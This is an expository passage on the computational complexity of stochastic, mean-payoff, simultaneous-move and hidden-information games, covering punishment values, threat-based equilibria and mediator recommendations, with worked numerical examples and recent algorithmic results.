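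Other payoff rules lead to closely related problems. In a mean-payoff game, players care about the long-run average reward per move. In a parity game, each state carries a whole number, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even or odd. Parity games are used to check whether a computer system meets its specification. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) shows how to turn a parity game with chance moves directly into a simple stochastic game of polynomial size. Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that simple stochastic games, mean-payoff games with chance moves, and discounted games whose discount factor is part of the input are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor.

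### Knowing the value without knowing the strategy

In a discounted game, players can use the values to choose their actions, since any action that attains the maximum or minimum is optimal. This can fail when the payoff is the long-run average reward. Suppose the follower can wait, which gives no reward and returns to the same state, or collect, which leads to a reward of 1 per move forever. The state has value 1, and both actions lead to a state of value 1, so both attain the maximum. But a follower who always waits gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting is worth 9 and waiting once before collecting is worth 8.1, so only collecting attains the maximum.

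Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, prove that finding optimal strategies in a mean-payoff game without chance moves is as hard when every value is known as when none is, up to polynomial factors. A leader who knows the punishment value therefore knows what to promise, but may still lack a strategy that carries out the threat.

Even knowing the follower's best resistance doesn't help. Suppose the follower, at state X, can stop the dispute for a long-run average of 0 or reopen it, which gives the follower 1 and leads to the leader's state Y. At Y the leader can close the dispute, also for an average of 0, or return it to X. Stopping is optimal for the follower, and returning the dispute to X is a best response to a follower who stops. But against a follower who keeps reopening, returning it gives the follower 1 every two moves,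 or ½ on average, so the leader should close the dispute at Y instead. Dorfman and Zwick show that finding an optimal strategy for one player remains as hard as the whole problem even when an optimal strategy for the other is given.

Theorems of this kind link problems without establishing how hard those problems are. When Dorfman and Zwick wrote in October 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games was known, but that changed within weeks.

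### The algorithms of 2026

The first large step came from parity games. In *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, Calude, Jain and colleagues (2017) reduced the bound on the running time for n states and m different numbers from n^O(√n) to about n^(log m + 6). In a quasipolynomial running time, such as n^(log n), the exponent grows very slowly. Researchers tried and failed to extend the various methods for parity games to mean-payoff games.

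On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal AI model. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) counts 372 major open problems among those the manuscripts solve. Fortnow's guide from the next day, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists a group of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

The manuscript on turn-taking games with chance moves concerns the long-run average. According to Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, it finds all the states whose value is at least zero in a number of steps of the order

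2^O((log(L+2))²),

where L is the length of the game's description. Leaving out the constants, a description of length 1,024 gives 2¹⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an exponential algorithm. Testing against zero is enough to find the values themselves. Subtracting a number c from every reward lowers every value by c, so one can test whether a value is at least c for any c and narrow it down.

A polynomial-time algorithm followed in November. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists it as finding the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, where players take turns and see everything. Such an algorithm had existed since 2013 for games with a fixed discount factor. For the other payoff rules, Andersson and Miltersen's equivalences show that a polynomial-time solution for one gives a polynomial-time solution for the rest, so it matters little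 which one an algorithm handles directly. A leader can therefore compute the harshest punishment in polynomial time even in a game that may never end.

Lu and colleagues give an algorithm for mean-payoff games with a fixed number of chance states. Its number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many bits are needed to write the rewards and probabilities. When there are no chance states, it is a strongly polynomial algorithm for the games that Dorfman and Zwick studied. It returns strategies as well as values.

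Lu and colleagues start from an old result that strategies optimal with discounting are also optimal for the long-run average if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. But γ may have to be exponentially close to 1, even with one player and one chance state. The number of rounds of value iteration and the 2013 bound on strategy iteration both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so both become too large to be useful here. Lu and colleagues therefore needed a method for discounted games whose running time does not depend on γ.

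When there are no chance states, the method keeps a strategy for each player and computes exactly what each one guarantees. At each state, one player's strategy secures at least some amount, the other's concedes at most some larger amount, and the true value lies in between. Each round improves both strategies so that the largest gap between these amounts at least halves. The algorithm finds the improvement with a search technique from OpenAI's linear programming paper. A player changes an action only where the change raises that player's guarantee, so the method avoids the cycling that can occur when both players switch greedily at the same time.

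The gap reaches exactly zero after polynomially many rounds, although halving alone would only shrink it. The gap is always a difference between payoffs of particular strategies, and each of these payoffs is a short sum of numbers from one fixed list. Lu and colleagues prove that such differences fall into a limited number of clusters separated by wide empty stretches. Because the gap keeps halving, it stays in each cluster for only a few rounds and jumps across the stretches between them.

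The algorithm handles chance states one at a time. It replaces a chance state with an ending that pays an amount x and solves the smaller game without knowing x. Whenever the solution depends on whether x is above or below some number y, it solves the smaller game with x = y and checks whether the chance state would then be worth more or less than y.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let a fair coin at state R either end the game with a payoff of 0 or lead to S, where the follower can take 2 and finish or go back to R. If x is the value of R, the follower should go back only if 0.9x is more than 2, so the turning point is y = 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22. If going back to R were replaced by an ending that paid 2.22, R would be worth 0.9 × ½ × 2 = 0.9. This is less than 2.22, so the true x is below the turning point, the follower takes the 2, and R is worth 0.9.

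Each comparison made while solving the smaller game may require solving that game again in full, so every added chance state roughly squares the running time. The running time for a game of size N with k chance states is N^O(2ᵏ). This is polynomial for any fixed k, but with ten chance states the exponent is on the order of a thousand.

Better bounds had been known for some time for simple stochastic games with few chance states. Gimbert and Horn observed that if one knows how the chance states rank from best to worst, the rest of the game is easy to solve, since one player tries to reach the best and the other the worst. Trying every ranking takes 120 attempts for five chance states and 3,628,800 for ten. For a game with n states and k fair coins, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen reduced the time to the order of k × 2ᵏ × (k log k + n).

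### Equilibria held together by threats

The values of these zero-sum games also produce equilibria in endless games where the players' interests conflict only in part. Frank Thuijsman and T. E. S. Raghavan proved in 1997 that every finite turn-taking stochastic game in which players care about long-run averages has an equilibrium without lotteries. Their construction for two players is short:

1. For each player, solve the zero-sum game in which that player maximises their own average and the other tries to lower it.
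2. Let each player follow the optimal strategy from their own game.
3. If a player departs from it, the other switches for good to the punishing strategy from that player's game.

A player who follows the plan gets at least their punishment value from every state, because their strategy guarantees it whatever the other player does. A player who departs from the plan at state s gets at most their punishment value from s, and rewards collected before the departure do not affect a long-run average, so no player gains by departing. The threats need not be credible in the sense of the previous section.

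The only hard step in this recipe is solving one zero-sum game per player, so with the 2026 algorithms the whole recipe runs in polynomial time. But the equilibrium it finds may not be a good one. When the buyer and the supplier repeat their game forever, the recipe finds an equilibrium in which the supplier cheats and fights, while the buyer carries on and keeps whatever goods arrive. The payoffs are (3, 5) per order, although threats can also support an equilibrium with delivery and payment, where the payoffs are (6, 6).

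Threats require players to remember that someone has deviated. A game that Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman published in 2005 shows how different the problem is without memory. It has two states and a discount factor of ¾.

| State | Acting player | Action | Rewards (player 1, player 2) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | keep | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | player 1 | send | (0, 3) | 2 |
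| 2 | player 2 | keep | (3, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | send | (0, 0) | 1 |

Each player can get 4 at their own state by always keeping, but no pair of fixed memoryless choices is stable. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 does better to send, for 9. If player 1 always sends, player 2 also does better to send, for about 5.14. If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing by sending, so player 1 keeps. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 does better to keep too, which returns us to the first case.

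In the only memoryless equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. From state 1, player 1's expected payoff is 4 and player 2's is about 5.33.

Players who can remember earlier moves do better. Suppose player 1 sends, player 2 keeps twice and then sends, and they repeat this forever. From state 1, this plan is worth 5.76 to player 1 and 6.31 to player 2. Each player's punishment value at their own state is 4. The plan is worth more than that to the acting player at every step, with a low of 4.41 for player 2 on arriving at state 2, so neither player gains by breaking it.

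Finding a memoryless equilibrium means choosing lotteries for all the states together so that no player can gain by changing their own. Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford proved in 2022 that this is PPAD-hard in discounted turn-taking games with many players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is among the hardest of them.

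Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang showed in the same year that two players are enough to make the problem hard. Their result holds for a fixed discount factor and a fixed error tolerance, and even for a weaker solution in which players decide whether to follow a mediator's plan before they hear any recommendation. The problem is no longer hard if the plan may depend on the time as well as the state, and they give a polynomial-time method for players to learn such a plan.

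## Simultaneous moves, hidden information and more players

So far, the two players have taken turns and seen everything that happened. In Shapley's original games, they moved simultaneously. Suppose that at some states both players choose at the same time, then immediately see each other's choice.

### A matrix game at every state

If the follower chooses a and the leader chooses b at state s, the follower can expect

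M(a,b) = r₂(s,a,b) + Σ P(s,a,b,s′) V(s′).

These numbers form a matrix, and V(s) is the value of the zero-sum game with that matrix. A linear program computes V(s), and the players may need lotteries to achieve it. Backward induction still goes from the last state to the first, and the proof that its values are exact still works if the best lottery at each state replaces the best action. The harshest threat still doesn't lower the leader's payoff, for the same reason as before.

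Simultaneous moves make the numbers harder to handle, however, because each step back can double the length of the values, whereas in a turn-taking game each step adds a fixed number of digits.

To see how, suppose that state X is worth x to the follower and state Y is worth 1 − x. Add an earlier state X′ with these outcomes:

| X′ | Leader: left | Leader: right |
|---|---|---|
| Follower: top | go to X | end with 0 |
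| Follower: bottom | end with 0 | go to Y |

If the follower chooses "top" with probability 1 − x, they get (1 − x)x on average against "left" and x(1 − x) against "right". If the leader chooses "left" with probability 1 − x, the follower gets the same amount from either row. So X′ is worth x(1 − x). Now add a state Y′:

| Y′ | Leader: left | Leader: right |
|---|---|---|
| Follower: top | go to Y | end with 1 |
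| Follower: bottom | end with 1 | go to X |

The same lotteries show that Y′ is worth 1 − x(1 − x). The two new states are again worth some number and 1 minus that number, so the construction can continue. Starting from a fair coin toss, which is worth ½, the values are:

| Stage | Value of X | Binary digits after the point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 39/256 | 8 |
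| 4 | 8,463/65,536 | 16 |
| 20 | | 1,048,576 |

The numerators are always odd, so the fractions never simplify. A game with twenty stages needs only about 40 states, but writing down its exact value takes about a million bits. The number of bits doubles with each stage because the probabilities in the best lottery take as many bits to write as the values, and the follower's payoff multiplies them together. In a turn-taking game, the program multiplies values only by the probabilities given in the rules.

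Approximate values still take little computation. If every entry of a matrix changes by at most e, the value of the matrix game changes by at most e, because each player can keep the same lottery and lose at most e. Rounding errors therefore add up from state to state but are not amplified. If the program rounds each value in the 20-stage game to 24 binary digits, the total error is below one in a million.

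It can still be hard to decide whether a game's exact value is above or below a given number. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that, for games that always end, with no chance moves and two actions per player, deciding whether the value is at least ½ is at least as hard as a problem called PosSLP. PosSLP asks whether a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, gives a positive final result. That result may be far too long to write out. For example, squaring 2 twenty times in a row gives a number with more than a million binary digits.

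Their proof turns each step of the list into a few states. Let c(s) be the first player's probability of winning from state s minus the probability of losing. Given two states where c is x and y, Asadi and Chatterjee use lotteries whose probabilities depend on x and y to build a state where c is xy/8. Repeated multiplication can bring the value of a state extremely close to ½ without reaching it. A leader can avoid the problem by adding a small margin to the promise, as with the approximate values of endless games.

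If a simultaneous-move game can go on forever, its exact value may be irrational. Suppose each player chooses one of two actions. If the choices differ, the follower gets 1. If both choose the second action, the follower gets 0. If both choose the first, the game starts again with probability ½ and otherwise ends with the follower getting 0. The value v then satisfies v = 1/(2 − v/2), so v = 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

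Near-optimal strategies in such endless games may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponentially many digits. Asadi and Chatterjee write them instead as short sums and differences of powers of two, such as 2⁻¹ − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They can then check a proposed approximate value, together with strategies and bounds that support it, in polynomial time. Finding the value may still take longer.

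### What a recommendation gives away

Simultaneous moves do more damage to the test for whether a player will obey. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The payoffs are (row player, column player):

| | yield | dare |
|---|---|---|
| yield | (6, 6) | (2, 7) |
| dare | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

A mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than (0, 0), each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player their own move. If the mediator tells you to dare, you know the other player will yield, so obeying gives you 7 and disobeying gives you 6. If the mediator tells you to yield, the other player is equally likely to yield or dare, so obeying gives you (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying gives you (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of 5.

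So at the same state, disobeying is worth 6 after one recommendation and 3.5 after the other. One floor per state is enough in a turn-taking game, but not here. Suppose the mediator always tells both players to yield. Each would get 6 by obeying and 7 by daring, so the test must reject this plan, which requires a floor above 6. But under the mediator's plan above, a player told to yield gets only 4 by obeying, so accepting that plan requires a floor of 4 or less. The punishment value from the zero-sum game is 2, because a player can get at most 2 against an opponent who always dares. With that value as the floor, the test would accept both plans.

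The value of disobeying also depends on the rest of the plan. Suppose the mediator tells both players to yield half the time and picks (2, 7) and (7, 2) a quarter of the time each. A player who hears "yield" now expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, so obeying and disobeying both have an expected payoff of 4⅔. Each player gets 5.25 on average, the highest equal payoff that a mediator can arrange.

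If the game continues after this state, the condition for a follower who hears a is that, for every other action a′,

(onward utility from obeying a) ≥ Σ Pr(b | a) × [r₂(s,a′,b) + Σ P(s,a′,b,s′) V(s′)],

where Pr(b | a) is the probability that the leader is about to play b, given that the follower heard a. The first sum runs over the leader's actions b. Backward induction still provides V(s′), so part of the original calculation survives. But there is now a separate condition for each pair of a recommended action and an alternative, and each one involves the probabilities of several outcomes at once. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues needs a single floor at each state, so it does not apply here.

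### Deviations that nobody notices

Hidden information weakens the argument for the harshest threat. Suppose that in the buyer's game the post loses one parcel in ten, and a buyer who receives nothing can't tell whether the supplier cheated. The buyer then carries on or sues, with the same payoffs as at state C. An honest supplier whose parcel is lost has not made the 2 that a cheater makes.

| Buyer's response when nothing arrives | Lowest probability of payment that works | Buyer's payoff |
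|---|---|---|
| always carry on | 0.87 | 6.17 |
| always sue | 0.54 | 7.07 |
| sue only cheats, if the buyer could tell | 0.50 | 7.50 |

Suing is still the better policy, but the buyer now has to sue whenever the post loses a parcel, even though the supplier is honest. If the post lost more than 4/13 of all parcels (about 31%), the buyer would do better to carry on. The same limit applies to suppliers who cheat by accident.

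The earlier argument for the harshest threat still applies to situations that only disobedience can cause, such as an empty box arriving with its seal intact. If an obedient follower can also cause the situation through bad luck, the argument no longer applies and the leader's own rewards matter, as they do when followers slip.

Even when a deviation is obvious, the leader may not know which one occurred. The harshest response to one deviation may be mild against another, just as none of the buyer's threats was harshest against both suppliers with good lawyers and suppliers without them.

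### Zero-sum games when players don't know the state

The punishment game is harder to solve if the players cannot see the state. In a small bluffing game, for example, the follower draws a high or low card with equal probability and looks at it. They can fold and lose 1, or bet. If they bet, the leader, who has not seen the card, can either give up, in which case the follower wins 1, or call. After a call, the follower wins 2 if the card is high and loses 2 if it is low.

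Backward induction would start with the leader's decision. The leader should give up against a high card and call against a low one, but doesn't know which one the follower holds. The probability of a high card after a bet depends on how often the follower bets with a low card. The follower's earlier decision depends in turn on how often the leader calls, so neither decision can be solved first.

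In the solution, the follower always bets with a high card and bets with a low card a third of the time, so after a bet the card is high with probability 3/4. If the leader calls, it loses an average of 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1, the same as if it gives up. The leader calls two-thirds of the time, which makes the follower indifferent between betting and folding with a low card. The game's value to the follower is 1/3.

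One could find this by listing every strategy and solving a matrix game, but the lists grow too fast. With 13 different cards, the follower has 2¹³ = 8,192 deterministic strategies, because each one specifies whether to bet or fold with every card. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, avoid listing strategies by working with sequences. A sequence is a list of one player's own moves up to some point, together with what that player knew at each move. With 13 cards, the follower has only 27 sequences: a bet and a fold for each card, and the empty sequence before any move.

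A strategy assigns a weight to each sequence, which is the probability that the player makes every move in the sequence if chance and the opponent allow it. The weights of "bet" and "fold" after a given card must add up to the weight of the sequence that came before them. The probability of reaching any ending is the probability of the chance events leading to it times one weight for each player. If one player's weights are fixed, the expected payoff is therefore linear in the other's, and linear programming can find the best strategies.

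In the two-card game, let c be the probability that the leader calls and g the probability that the leader gives up. The leader's linear program is to minimise v(high) + v(low) subject to

- v(high) ≥ −½ and v(high) ≥ ½(2c + g);
- v(low) ≥ −½ and v(low) ≥ ½(−2c + g);
- c + g = 1, with neither number negative.

Each v is the most the follower can get from that card, multiplied by the card's probability of ½. The first inequality in each pair is for folding and the second is for betting. Together they carry out the follower's half of backward induction by requiring each v to be at least what any action brings. In a longer game, what an action brings would include the v of the follower's next decisions. The minimum is at c = 2/3, where v(high) is 5/6 and v(low) is −½, for a total of 1/3.

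The program's size grows only in proportion to the game tree if each player remembers everything they have seen and done. I. V. Romanovskii published the central idea in 1962, and Reinhard Selten, Koller and Megiddo, and von Stengel later found it independently. Programmers have since used it on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with about ten million positions.

However, the method needs the game in tree form. When players see every move, a program can merge all histories that lead to the same state. When some information is hidden, two histories may lead to the same state but leave the players with different beliefs about it, so merging them can change the game.

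### Advice for players who know different things

Finding the best plan of recommendations is harder than solving the zero-sum game. In *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, von Stengel and Forges showed that a polynomial number of constraints describes every EFCE of a two-player game with hidden information if the players remember their own past and there are no chance moves. With chance moves, no such description exists unless P = NP, and finding the best EFCE is NP-hard.

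A game built from a logical formula shows why chance matters. Chance picks one clause of the formula. Player 1 sees the clause and names one of its literals. Player 2 learns only which variable the literal contains, and sets that variable to true or false. Both players get 1 if this makes the literal true and 0 otherwise.

Player 2's recommendation cannot depend on the clause, because player 2 is in the same position whichever clause came up. Each deterministic plan the mediator might draw therefore gives every variable one fixed truth value. The players can be certain of winning only if some set of truth values satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. If player 2 could see the literal, the players would always win. If player 2 cannot see it and the only clauses are "x" and "not x", they win half the time.

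Neither player has a reason to disobey a plan that always wins, so the difficulty comes from coordinating two players who know different things. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this hardness result doesn't apply to turn-taking games with open moves. Farina and Sandholm's exact algorithm, described earlier, covers an intermediate case where players may hide their moves but both see every chance move.

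### More players who take turns

When players take turns and see every move, backward induction can still compute punishment values with more than two players. To punish one player, the others can act as a single opponent that minimizes the deviator's payoff. The recursion takes the largest value at the deviator's states and the smallest at everyone else's. It records one action at each punisher's state, so the punishers don't need to randomize or coordinate during play. A game with k players needs k backward passes, one for each possible deviator. Because everyone sees every move, everyone knows whom to punish.

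Suppose a trade association joins the buyer's game and chooses the action at state D, where it can exclude the supplier from the market and leave the supplier with 0. If the buyer and the association both commit to their threats, being sued is worth 0 to the supplier, and cheating is worth only the immediate 2. The buyer then needs to pay with probability only 1/3, and its payoff rises from 8 to 8⅔.

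The rest of the plan does get harder with three players. The trade-off curves become surfaces, and a floor cuts a surface along a curve instead of at a single point, so the binary search of Zhang and colleagues doesn't carry over directly.

### Punishers who cannot share a coin

With three or more players and simultaneous moves, even the punishment values can be hard to compute, because the punishers may have to randomize together without the deviator knowing what they will do.

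Suppose a deviator goes left or right, and two punishers each block one side. The deviator gets 0 if both punishers block the side the deviator chose, and 1 otherwise. If the punishers can secretly toss one coin together, they always block the same side, and the deviator gets ½ on average. If each punisher tosses a separate coin, both block the deviator's side only a quarter of the time, and the deviator gets ¾ on average. No other pair of independent lotteries gives the deviator less.

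*Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) gives a game in which the lowest payoff that independent punishers can hold a deviator to is irrational. Each of two punishers chooses "first" or "second". The deviator bets that both chose "first", that punisher A chose "second", or that punisher B chose "second", and gets 1 for a correct bet. The best independent punishment is for each punisher to choose "first" with probability p, where p² = 1 − p. This holds the deviator to an expected payoff of (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the punishers could coordinate their random choices, they could hold the deviator to 1/3.

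In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007), Borgs, Chayes and colleagues show that finding the best independent punishment is NP-hard, even approximately. Their proof uses the problem of colouring a network's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes have the same colour. Each punisher picks a node and a colour for it. The deviator picks one of the punishers and guesses their node, and gets 1 if the guess is right or if the punishers give one node two colours or two linked nodes the same colour.

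If a network with n nodes has a valid colouring with three colours, the punishers can agree on one beforehand and each pick a node at random. They then never expose themselves, and the deviator guesses right with probability 1/n. If there is no valid colouring, the deviator can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Either some punisher picks one node too often, which makes it easy to guess, or both spread their choices so evenly that they expose themselves with probability at least 4/(9n²). For example, four nodes that are all linked to each other need four colours, so the deviator gets at least 13/48, compared with 1/4 for a four-node network with a valid colouring. Determining which case a network falls into is NP-hard.

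Hansen and colleagues extend the result to larger errors, of 1/n^ε for any fixed ε > 0 in a game with n actions per player. They copy each action many times, which makes the table larger without changing the value. They also give a quasipolynomial algorithm for any fixed error. It works because a punisher loses little by mixing evenly over a short list of actions, with repeats allowed. With 1,000 actions per player, lists of 1,382 entries let the two punishers together get within 0.1 of the best punishment, but there are far too many pairs of such lists to try them all in practice.

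The difficulty of computing a punishment depends more on how many actions the deviator has than on how many the punishers have. If the deviator has k actions, each punisher needs to mix at most k of their own, so for any fixed k the value can be approximated to high accuracy in polynomial time.

A mediator removes the difficulty by supplying shared randomness. In an EFCE, the mediator stops advising the deviator but keeps advising everyone else, so the punishers can coordinate their random choices in secret. They again act as a single opponent, so the punishment value is the value of a two-player zero-sum game, which linear programming can solve.

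Without a mediator, the difficulty carries over to repeated games. Littman and Stone's fast algorithm for finding equilibria covers only two players. Borgs and colleagues show that no algorithm can be fast in general for three players unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomized algorithm. This holds even in games where the threat point is trivial.

Their proof takes a two-player game and adds a third player, the "kibitzer". In each round, the kibitzer names one of the two players and an action available to that player. If that action would have earned more than the one the player chose, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. Every player can guarantee at least 0, and the payoffs add up to 0, so in equilibrium everyone gets exactly 0. But the kibitzer can make a profit whenever the other two are not playing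 an equilibrium of the original game, so they have to play one. Finding an equilibrium of the repeated game therefore also gives an equilibrium of the original game, which is PPAD-hard to find.

Encryption gets around this result when players have limited computing power. If public-key encryption is secure, punishers can agree on a secret coin flip by exchanging messages that the deviator sees but cannot decipher in time. They can then punish as a single opponent, and an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game can be found in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.
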